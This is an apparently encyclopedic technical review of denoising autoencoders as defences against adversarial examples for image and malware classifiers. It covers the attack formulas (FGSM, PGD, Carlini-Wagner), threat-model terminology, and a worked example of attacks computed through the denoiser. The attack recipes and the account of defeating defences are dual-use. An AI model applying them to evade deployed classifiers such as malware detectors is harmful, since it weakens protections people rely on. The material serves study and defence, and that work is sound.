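# Denoising autoencoders as defences against adversarial examples: results in image, speech and malware classification

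## What a denoising autoencoder does and what it is asked to defend against

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that learns to turn a corrupted input back into the clean original. It might remove random speckle from a photograph or fill in blanked-out entries in a list of software features. Since 2014, researchers have also placed these networks in front of image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors, hoping to remove the small changes an attacker has made to force a wrong answer.

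### The network and its training

A plain autoencoder has two parts. The encoder maps an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) to an internal representation, and the decoder maps that representation back to something the same size as x. Training adjusts both parts to make the output match the input as closely as possible. A network with enough capacity can do this perfectly by copying the input, so it may learn little about the data. The traditional remedy is to make the internal representation smaller than the input, which forces the network to compress.

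Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, took another route and made the task harder. For each training example x they produced a randomly damaged version x̃, passed x̃ through the encoder and decoder to get an output g(x̃), and then compared that output with the clean x. In its commonest form, the quantity that training drives down is the squared distance between the two, averaged over the training set:

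L = ‖x − g(x̃)‖²

For binary data, cross-entropy is usually used instead, as it was in the 2008 experiments. The network can no longer succeed by copying its input, because a copy of x̃ is still corrupted. To fill in a blanked pixel, it has to estimate the pixel's value from the surviving ones, so it has to learn how the parts of an ordinary input are related.

None of this had anything to do with attackers. The 2008 paper used denoising as a warm-up exercise, a way to give the layers of a deep network sensible starting weights before the real training began. In a longer follow-up, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, were explicit that denoising was a means of learning useful features and that they were not trying to build a good denoiser. The same paper describes three kinds of corruption that most later work has reused:

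- Gaussian noise adds a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every value. It suits real-valued data.
- Masking noise picks a fraction of the values at random and sets them to zero.
- Salt-and-pepper noise picks a fraction of the values at random and sets each to its minimum or maximum on a coin flip. It suits data that is binary or nearly so, such as black-and-white images.

The defence literature added adversarial perturbations to the kinds of corruption used in training. Gu and Rigazio (2014), who first proposed the autoencoder as a defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained one version to recover the original inputs from copies with Gaussian noise and another to recover them from adversarial examples. They also trained the second version to return clean inputs unchanged, which was sensible because most inputs to a deployed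 system are clean.

### Putting the denoiser in front of a classifier

The defended system computes f(g(x)), where x is the input, g is the denoiser and f is the classifier, so the classifier receives only the denoiser's output. Much of the appeal is that the classifier need not change. Someone with a working malware detector can put a denoiser in front of it without retraining the detector.

The reason to expect this to work is geometric. Every possible 28-by-28 greyscale image can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Nearly all of these points look like static, and the ones that look like handwritten digits lie close to a thin, curved surface called a manifold. Random damage usually pushes a point off the surface, and a denoiser learns to push it back, with larger steps for points that are further away. If an attacker's changes also push the input off the surface, the denoiser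 should undo them too, and the classifier will then receive an input similar to its training data. Meng and Chen (2017) based their defence in *MagNet* on this argument, though they presented the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold as something researchers suspect.

This leaves open whether a denoiser trained to remove random corruption can also remove corruption chosen by an attacker. It also leaves open what happens when the attacker takes g into account, since g is also a neural network and therefore a possible target for adversarial examples.

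### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as classifying malware as "benign".

The perturbation budget is the number that defines how "slightly" an attacker may change an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, in which the attacker may submit any x′ for which the distance D(x, x′) is at most ε. Most of the literature uses one of three distances. The L0 distance counts how many values differ, however large each difference is. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ distance, also called the max norm, is the largest change to any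 single value, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

Comparing budgets from different papers requires checking the units, because some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. An ε of 16 on the second scale is about 0.06 on the first. An attacker who modifies malware has to preserve its behaviour, not its appearance, so studies of malware detectors tend to limit which features may change, or how many.

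*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a tiny change to each input can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker can raise the total by ε·m·n by shifting each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has less effect because the shifts mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equally large, randomly shifting each input by plus or minus ε typically moves the total by only about ε·m·√n, which is 28 times less for a 784-pixel digit.

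Random noise and adversarial noise of equal size affect a classifier very differently, so a denoiser's success against random noise is poor evidence that it will stop attacks. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Training it on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training a similar but larger network on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. A denoiser trained on random noise may still work against attacks because, unlike a noise-trained classifier, it alters the input and may erase a pattern that was absent from its training data.

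### Three standard attacks

Nearly every study in this field uses one or more of three attacks. In all three, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) with respect to the input, and uses it to work out how to change each pixel to make the answer worse.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step and spends the whole L∞ budget on it:

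x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. The attack needs only one gradient computation. Although crude, it gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9% at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

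The projection Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence came from classifiers with no preprocessing in front of them. Some defences distort the gradients that attacks like PGD follow, an effect called gradient masking, which can make a weak defence look strong.

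**The Carlini-Wagner attack** turns the problem round. Instead of doing as much harm as possible within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change δ that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote it as:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ in its valid range

h(x′) = max( M(x′) − Z(x′), −κ )

Z is the classifier's raw score for the class the attacker wants, and M is the highest raw score among all the other classes, so h falls to zero or below once the attack has succeeded. The constant c sets how much the attack's success matters relative to the size of the change, and the attacker finds a good value by repeated search. With a higher κ, the classifier must make the mistake with more confidence. This usually requires a larger change, but the resulting examples transfer better, meaning they more often fool models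 other than the one they were made for.

All three recipes use a gradient or a score from "the model", which can mean two things when a denoiser is in place. The attacker can compute against f alone, ignoring the denoiser, or treat f(g(x)) as one network and compute through both parts, which is an end-to-end attack. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the results often differ. Which attack a study ran usually depends on what the attacker was allowed to know.

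### What the attacker knows

There are four levels worth separating.

A black-box attacker does not know the weights of the classifier or the denoiser. The attacker can send inputs and observe the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them to fool the target too.

A defence-blind attacker has the classifier in full but computes the attack as if no denoiser were there. Some papers say "oblivious" or "zero-knowledge".

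A grey-box attacker knows that a denoiser is in use and what kind it is, and may also know its architecture and training data, but doesn't have its trained weights. The obvious approach is to train a similar denoiser, attack that one end to end, and again rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the real system.

A white-box attacker has everything, weights included, and can attack the real system end to end.

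Carlini and Wagner made much the same distinctions for attacks on detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which separates zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Not everyone adopted those names, and abstracts are hard to compare because "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers. In MagNet, a "grey-box" attacker knows everything about the defence except its weights. In *MalPurifier*, a defence for Android malware detectors, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use "grey-box" for a much weaker attacker, who knows the detector and ignores the purifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, report results against "white-box" attacks that targeted only the classifier, and concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would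 be the right word. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the undefended network and does not know that a defence exists.

| Source | Term in the source | What the attacker has | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen | Black-box | The classifier, but not the defence's weights; attacks computed on the classifier | Defence-blind |
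| Meng and Chen | Grey-box | The classifier, and all of the defence except its weights | Grey-box |
| Zhou and colleagues | Grey-box | The classifier only | Defence-blind |
| Liao and colleagues | White-box | The classifier only | Defence-blind |
| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | Black-box | The classifier only | Defence-blind |

The same test, in which the attacker has the classifier and ignores the defence, is therefore called white-box, grey-box or black-box in different papers. The confusion arises because one label covers both how much the attacker knows about the classifier and how much they know about the defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a survey of detection methods, treats these separately and uses the labels only for knowledge of the classifier. Few papers are that careful, so the only safe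 way to tell what was tested is to check which network was used to compute the attack's gradients.

Defence-blind results should count for very little, according to Carlini and colleagues, who call them an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying a defence-blind attacker at all. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. By contrast, Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. Meng and Chen think a white-box attacker is close to unstoppable and propose keeping the weights secret, just as a cipher's key is kept secret.

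Keeping a denoiser's weights secret is only partly like keeping a cipher key secret. Carlini and colleagues also accept secrets, provided the defender can replace them easily and nobody can extract them by querying the system. A denoiser's weights may meet the first condition, since the defender can always train another. But an attacker who can't use a nearly correct cipher key may still be able to use a similar denoiser, if adversarial examples made against it also work against the real one. Each study would have to measure whether they do.

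### Two numbers

Every study of such a defence should report at least two figures for the whole system f(g(x)). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Clean accuracy matters because a denoiser never reproduces its input exactly and may smooth away detail the classifier needs. Liao and colleagues tested a plain denoising autoencoder on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Against defence-blind attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the denoiser raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. On untouched photographs, it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the denoiser is worth using only when more than about one input in three is an attack. In malware detection, false alarms do further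 harm because people switch off a scanner that keeps flagging harmless apps.

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. A better attack can only lower it, so a published figure is an upper bound on the system's robustness. Definitions of success also differ. Meng and Chen's system can reject an input as suspicious, and they count a rejected adversarial example as a correct decision. This is reasonable for their design, but it makes their percentages hard to compare with those of a denoiser that must always give an answer.

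## The first experiment, and why an attacker can go through the denoiser

Gu and Rigazio ran their experiments in 2014, before the field had settled on reporting accuracy under attacks of a fixed maximum size. They let the attacker push a classifier's error to about 100% and measured how large a change to the input this took, so a better defence is one that forces larger changes. Their autoencoders removed nearly all of the damage from attacks designed against the classifier alone. But an attacker who targeted the autoencoder and classifier together needed smaller changes than one who attacked the classifier without an autoencoder.

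### Four classifiers and one attack

All the experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and Rigazio trained four classifiers: two plain networks with two hidden layers each (of 100 and 200 units), a classifier using 400 features learned by an autoencoder, and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. Their error rates on clean test digits ranged from 0.9% to 2.0%.

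The attack came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. For an image x and a wrong label l, the attacker looks for a change r that solves:

minimise c·‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. The attack is usually called L-BFGS, after the general-purpose optimisation routine it uses. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a suitable c for each image. Gu and Rigazio saved time by fixing one c per classifier, which they chose to keep the changes as small as possible while holding the average error above 99%.

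Both papers measure the size of a change by its distortion:

d = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

With n = 784 pixels, this is the L2 distance divided by 28. Gu and Rigazio's printed formula lacks the square root. This is probably a misprint, because their values are in the same range as those Szegedy and colleagues obtained with the square root on networks of the same shape. Fooling the four bare classifiers took average distortions of 0.084 to 0.098, so a typical pixel changed by a little under a tenth of its range.

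### Cleaning up attacks on the bare classifier

Gu and Rigazio first tried blurring the input. A small Gaussian blur cut the 100-unit network's error on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error on clean digits from 1.8% to 2.6%. Heavier blurring increased both error rates. Adding random noise to the input also recovered some of the digits, but neither method brought the error close to the rate on clean data.

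They then tested their autoencoders. The one trained on adversarial digits had three hidden layers. Its training examples came from MNIST's training set and its test examples from the test set, so it had not been trained on the digits it had to repair. They also checked whether an autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier could clean up attacks against another. Finally, they tested the autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise.

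| Classifier | Error under attack, no autoencoder | Autoencoder trained on attacks against this classifier | Autoencoder trained on attacks against another classifier | Denoising autoencoder, Gaussian noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 2.3–5.2% | 5.0% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.2–5.4% | 4.9% |
| Autoencoder features | 99.6% | 2.7% | 3.5–9.2% | 11.5% |
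| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 7.6–8.3% | 9.1% |

In the last column, a network trained only to remove random noise reduced the error from about 100% to between 4.9% and 11.5%. When the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the errors rose to between 10.0% and 16.3%. The autoencoders trained on adversarial examples raised the error on clean digits only slightly, from 0.9% to 1.1% for the convolutional network and from 1.8% to 2.1% for the 100-unit network.

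Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure, which an autoencoder can easily exploit. Using MNIST probably made the task easier. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its images are essentially binary, so a denoiser can remove much of the noise by pushing greyish pixels back to black or white. This method would not work on photographs. All the errors in the table also come from attacks that did not take the defence into account.

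### Attacking the two networks as one

Gu and Rigazio then combined the autoencoders trained on adversarial examples with the classifier and ran the same L-BFGS attack end to end. The attack succeeded again, with much smaller changes to the input.

| Classifier | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, autoencoder plus classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 42% |
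| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 41% |
| Autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 56% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 60% |

The defence that cut the convolutional network's error from 100% to 2.6% also let an informed attacker succeed with changes less than half as large. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the denoising autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, but give no figures.

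The combined network certainly fails, since the attack produced digits that fool it. The evidence that it is weaker than the bare classifier is less conclusive, because it comes from comparing two searches, and L-BFGS finds a small successful change, not necessarily the smallest. If the search worked badly on the bare classifiers, the gap would look larger than it is. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 41% to 60% on all four classifiers, but the result comes from one attack on one easy dataset.

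### The chain rule

Why the attack goes through at all takes only a few lines of calculus. Write z = g(x) for the denoiser's output and ℓ(z) for the classifier's loss on z. The denoiser's Jacobian at x, written J, is the table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output pixel i changes as input pixel j changes. A small change r to the input moves the denoiser's output by about J·r, and the loss then changes by about

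∇ℓ(z) · (J r) = (Jᵀ ∇ℓ(z)) · r

The gradient that the attacker needs is therefore

∇ₓ ℓ(g(x)) = Jᵀ ∇ℓ(g(x))

This is the classifier's gradient at the denoised input, multiplied by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, J. The attacker doesn't have to write out J, which for MNIST would have 784 × 784 entries. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, including the denoiser, computes the product directly by passing the classifier's gradient back through the denoiser's layers. The attacker can therefore treat a differentiable denoiser as extra layers at the front of the network.

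A defence-blind attacker uses ∇ℓ(x), as if the denoiser did nothing and J were the identity, so the resulting change may lie in a direction that J cancels. An end-to-end attacker looks for a change that J will pass on or enlarge in a direction that increases the classifier's loss.

Whether the combined network is weaker than the bare one depends on J. An ideal denoiser would cancel every change that pushes an input off the surface of ordinary digits, leaving the attacker only changes along the surface, such as reshaping a 3 to look more like an 8. It could not cancel those too without erasing the differences between digits that the classifier relies on.

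Szegedy and colleagues had already worked out how the sensitivities of successive layers combine. If layer k can stretch a change to its input by a factor of at most Lₖ, the whole network can stretch a change by at most the product L₁·L₂·…·L_K. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, they calculated factors between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers, which multiply to roughly 790,000. They point out that such a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. Putting a denoiser in front multiplies the bound by the denoiser's own factor. If the denoiser returns clean inputs unchanged, that factor is at least 1, because any two clean inputs come out as far apart as they went in. The denoiser therefore can't improve this guarantee, though it may help in practice.

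### A worked example

Three inputs are enough to show a denoiser stopping one attack and opening the way to a smaller one. Suppose a classifier computes the score

s(x) = x₁ + 10·x₂

and answers "A" when the score is positive and "B" when it is negative. In clean data, x₂ and x₃ are always zero. The input is (1, 0, 0), with a score of 1, so the answer is "A".

The most efficient way to lower the score is to move directly against its gradient, (1, 10, 0), which has length √101. A change of length 1/√101, or about 0.0995, brings the score to zero. The attacked input is then roughly (0.990, −0.099, 0), and any further step in that direction changes the answer to "B". Nearly all of the change is in x₂, which the classifier weights heavily even though it carries no information in clean data.

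Now put this denoiser in front:

g(x) = (x₁ + 20·x₃, 0, 0)

The denoiser returns every clean input unchanged. Given the attacked input, it sets x₂ back to zero and outputs (0.990, 0, 0), which scores 0.990. A defence-blind evaluation would show no loss of clean accuracy and a complete recovery from the attack.

The first row of this denoiser's Jacobian is (1, 0, 20) and the other two rows are zero. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose gives

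Jᵀ (1, 10, 0) = (1, 0, 20)

This is the gradient of the combined score, x₁ + 20·x₃, and its length is √401. A change of length 1/√401, or about 0.050, is therefore enough to fool the combined system, which is half of what the bare classifier needed. The new attacked input is roughly (0.9975, 0, −0.0499). It would be harmless without the denoiser, because the classifier ignores x₃ and would score it 0.9975.

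Some kinds of training would never correct the coefficient of 20, even though it looks contrived. Attacks computed against this classifier alone leave x₃ unchanged, since the score doesn't depend on it. If an autoencoder were trained on those attacks and on clean data, as Gu and Rigazio's first ones were, x₃ would be 0 in every training example, so any coefficient would fit equally well. Gu and Rigazio offer a similar explanation, that an autoencoder trained without reference to the classification task may have more blind spots with respect to that task.

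Gaussian noise on all three inputs would expose the flaw immediately, because noise of 0.1 on x₃ shifts the output by 2, twice the size of the signal. Small noise of standard deviation σ adds about σ²·‖J‖² to the average squared error, where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. Training on noise therefore reduces the denoiser's total sensitivity over all directions. But an attacker needs only one direction in which the sensitivity is still high, and with 784 pixels there are many to search.

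Larger experiments have since found the same weakness. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier of small colour photographs that had already been trained on adversarial examples. On its own, the classifier got 43.29% right under a PGD attack. With the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues in front and the attack running through both, accuracy fell to 7.86%. Two other denoising networks also lowered it, to 27.35% and 13.71%. The adversarial images were an average distance of 7.51 from the clean originals before denoising and 18.68 after, so the denoiser was amplifying the attacker's changes. Attacks computed through a denoiser also broke the published versions of MagNet and the guided denoiser. In 2025, *FlowPure* reported that every purification defence it studied, including its own,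 collapsed against a fully informed attacker.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio's response was to drop the separate denoiser and make the classifier itself less sensitive. They borrowed a penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, had trained to reconstruct its input while keeping the Jacobian of its internal representation small. Gu and Rigazio wanted to apply this to a whole classifier with output y and correct answer t, by minimising

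L(t, y) + λ·‖∂y/∂x‖

averaged over the training set. The second term is the size of the network's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and λ sets its weight. Training on inputs with Gaussian noise approaches the same objective as the noise shrinks to zero, but it takes many passes through the data.

Computing the full Jacobian at every training step was too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately:

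L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ·‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and h₀ is the input. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of these layer Jacobians, so shrinking each of them limits the product. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that this shortcut restricts what the network can learn. It penalises a layer for being sensitive even in directions that the next layer ignores.

They called the result a Deep Contractive Network. For the 100-unit classifier, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while clean error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. For the other three classifiers, the distortion needed rose by between 8% and 17%. An attacker who made these somewhat larger changes could still fool all four on essentially every digit. Adding Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers during training was much simpler and almost as effective. For the 200-unit classifier, it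 raised the distortion needed from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty, with the same clean error of 2.0%.

Within weeks, Goodfellow and colleagues described the work as one of the first steps towards models that resist adversarial examples, but added that no model had yet done this while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* says the Deep Contractive Network was reasonably robust to L-BFGS attacks, and notes that many stronger attacks had appeared since.

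The penalty has since worked better than the layer-by-layer version suggested it would. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the gradient of the whole network's loss with respect to the input, using only clean photographs from ImageNet. Their classifier kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, when pixel values could change by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training, reached 56.12% but required more computation.

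The penalty worked with units that have a smooth response curve but largely failed with ReLUs, which have a sharp corner at zero. Gu and Rigazio's two plain networks used ReLUs, which may partly explain their small gains. More recent gains have also been small. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) compared several Jacobian penalties on a 100-class photograph dataset, and the best raised accuracy under a weak, two-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 14.5%.

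## Image studies in which the attacker ignores the denoiser

Gu and Rigazio had shown by the end of 2014 that an attacker can successfully attack the denoiser and classifier together, but many later image studies ran only the easier half of their experiment, in which the attacker ignores the denoiser. The researchers then measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered images after denoising. On handwritten digits, this accuracy is often above 80% and sometimes above 95%. On photographs it is usually much lower, and the denoiser also damages photographs that nobody has attacked.

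### Training the denoiser on the attack

The best figures come from denoisers trained on the same attack they were later tested on. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, defended a small MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. Their denoiser compressed the 784 pixel values through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and then expanded them again. They trained it on 60,000 clean digits and 60,000 FGSM examples, computed on the classifier with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. They also tried a cascade, in which a second autoencoder compressed the denoised digit to between 20 and 331 numbers, which the classifier took as input.

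At a test budget of 0.25, the undefended classifier got 2.55% of the attacked digits right, compared with 98.00% of clean ones. The denoiser raised the 2.55% to 95.96%. The table gives averages over FGSM budgets from 0 to 0.5, and over budgets from 0 to 3.5 for a version that limits L2 distance instead. The compression columns use the best size for each attack.

| Attack | Network used to compute it | No defence | Denoiser | Compression alone | Cascade |
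|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Same architecture as the classifier | 13.76% | 95.55% | 51.09% | 96.27% |
| FGSM | Larger network | 18.54% | 78.37% | 48.62% | 79.88% |
| L2 version | Same architecture as the classifier | 27.79% | 85.30% | 76.83% | 85.23% |
| L2 version | Larger network | 31.08% | 69.14% | 60.48% | 68.78% |

The choice of network for computing the attack mattered much more than the extra compression, which made little difference. FGSM examples computed from the larger network did slightly less harm to the undefended classifier, as expected when the attacker knows less about it, but far more harm to the defended one.

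In a follow-up, *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019) trained the denoiser on clean digits and their FGSM versions, half made with a budget of 0.25 and half with 0.50. They then discarded the decoder and trained a new classifier on the encoder's 47 output values, which cut the classifier's training time by a factor of 2.43. They reported retained accuracy, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct after the attack and the defence. Averaged over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50, retained accuracy on MNIST rose from 15.95% to 97.14% against attacks computed on the target classifier, and from 19.16% to 75.86% against attacks computed on a substitute network.

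Sahay and colleagues explain that the denoiser had learned to filter noise that follows the target classifier's gradient. They acknowledge that an attacker who has the target classifier may therefore do better to attack a substitute. Unusually, the attacker with more knowledge did worse, because the defender had trained on exactly that attack.

The high scores may have another cause that neither experiment tested, which is that the attack reveals information about the correct label. FGSM uses that label to compute its changes, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels partly depends on it. A denoiser trained on 60,000 of these patterns from one classifier might be using them to infer the label.

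The scores at the largest budgets can't be treated as robust accuracy. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same flat grey square, and no system could then classify more than about one in nine correctly. FGSM doesn't do this because it takes a single step in a direction chosen for the classifier without the denoiser.

### Training on random noise

A denoiser trained without adversarial examples gives a fairer test of whether removing ordinary noise also removes adversarial noise. In *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained one denoiser on Gaussian noise and another on salt-and-pepper noise, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked the classifiers without the denoisers, using seven algorithms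 and 100 correctly classified images for each attack. With so few images, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

The table shows the share of images that the classifier got right after denoising. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, makes large changes to a few influential pixels. The Carlini-Wagner and JSMA rows are for attacks targeting the class that the classifier ranked least likely.

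| Attack | MNIST, Gaussian | MNIST, salt-and-pepper | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 99.43% | 93.04% | 88.35% |
| FGSM | 82% | 40% | 19% | 34% |
| BIM | 71% | 6% | 22% | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 99% | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 83% | 12% | 87% | 90% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 41% | 68% | 21% | 70% |
| JSMA | 65% | 81% | 32% | 71% |
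| Average of all attacks | 73% | 38% | 39% | 66% |

On MNIST, each denoiser worked best against attacks that resembled its training noise. The Gaussian denoiser did much better than the salt-and-pepper denoiser against the first four attacks in the table, which change many pixels, as Gaussian noise does. The salt-and-pepper denoiser did better against the L0 attack and JSMA, which change a few pixels drastically, as salt-and-pepper noise does.

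That pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10, where the salt-and-pepper denoiser did better against every attack. A likely reason is that Chow and colleagues trained the Gaussian denoiser with noise of 0.3 for MNIST but only 0.01 for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 version learned to make only slight corrections. It lowered clean accuracy from 94.84% to 93.04%, while the salt-and-pepper denoiser lowered it to 88.35%.

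The system that combined the two denoisers accepted the classifier's answer only if it was the same for both denoised versions, and otherwise flagged the image as an attack. Its 86% "defence success rate" on MNIST overstates how much the combination helped, because it counts the 58% of adversarial digits that the system rejected as well as the 28% that it repaired.

In *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, Goel (2020) trained a denoiser on MNIST digits with added random noise for 30 passes, then on adversarial examples for two. The denoiser compressed each digit to 16 numbers.

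| Defence | Clean digits | FGSM at 0.1 | PGD at 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 23% | 20% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 95% | 84% | 65% |
| Dropout at test time | 96% | 79% | 62.5% |

Dropout at test time, which randomly switches off some of the classifier's units for each prediction, did nearly as well and ran eight times faster. Goel concludes that both defences generalise to other attacks and to larger budgets. The threshold for generalising was low, at 50% accuracy under PGD and 40% under FGSM with a budget of 0.2.

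A much simpler filter beat the autoencoder at a budget of 0.1, where the autoencoder's accuracy was 84%, an unimpressive figure for MNIST. The filter sets every pixel above 30% brightness to white and every other pixel to black. It gave 91% accuracy under FGSM at 0.1, with no loss on clean digits. An attacker who can raise a black pixel by only 0.1 can't get it past a threshold of 0.3, so the filter restores the background perfectly. Once the budget reached 0.3, the filter's accuracy fell to 5%. The autoencoder's main advantage in Goel's tests was that it kept working at larger budgets. Another simple filter, which rounds pixels to fewer brightness levels, did worse in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), where it raised MNIST accuracy under PGD at 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%.

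### A comparison that ranked denoising autoencoders poorly

*A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning* (Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas, 2020) compared several types of autoencoder on MNIST and concluded that the denoising type was the wrong choice for robustness. With a plain autoencoder in place, the neural network scored 97% under FGSM, 98% under a targeted version of FGSM and 97% under BIM. With a sparse autoencoder, which allows only a few internal units to be active at once, it scored 97%, 97% and 96%. With the denoising autoencoder, it scored 96% under FGSM but only 30% under each of the other two attacks.

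Catak and colleagues' result is weak evidence against denoising. They write that they did not use corrupted inputs, and training on such inputs is what defines a denoising autoencoder.

The two scores of 30% also look more like a fault in the model than the effect of an attack. In both tests the classifier answered "2", "6" or "7" for all 10,000 digits, and it still got about 99% of the real 2s, 6s and 7s right. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce nearly identical tables of errors, especially when one of them was meant to produce the answer "5", which the classifier never gave.

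The plain autoencoder's scores are also hard to compare with the 51.09% that Sahay and colleagues got from compression alone, because Catak and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for their attacks on the neural network.

### Why a fixed set of images is an easy test

These experiments show that a denoiser can often restore the right answers when an attacker has made adversarial images for an undefended classifier and can't revise them. This could happen in practice if, for example, a company adds a denoiser and someone keeps submitting old images. Sahay and colleagues argue that it matters to test against attackers who are unaware of the defence, because software updates can change a defence before attackers learn about it. That argument is reasonable if the defender does keep changing the denoiser.

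They also defend their focus on FGSM by arguing that slower, iterative attacks would cause a delay that might reveal the tampering. This argument is less convincing, since an attacker can usually prepare the images in advance.

These experiments don't test an attacker who adapts to the denoiser, and they can make the denoiser look more effective than it is. Chow and colleagues tested a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, on the adversarial digits they had made for their neural network. It classified 88% of them correctly on average without a denoiser, whereas the Gaussian denoiser had recovered only 73%. The attacks exploited weaknesses of that particular network, so using a different classifier avoided most of them.

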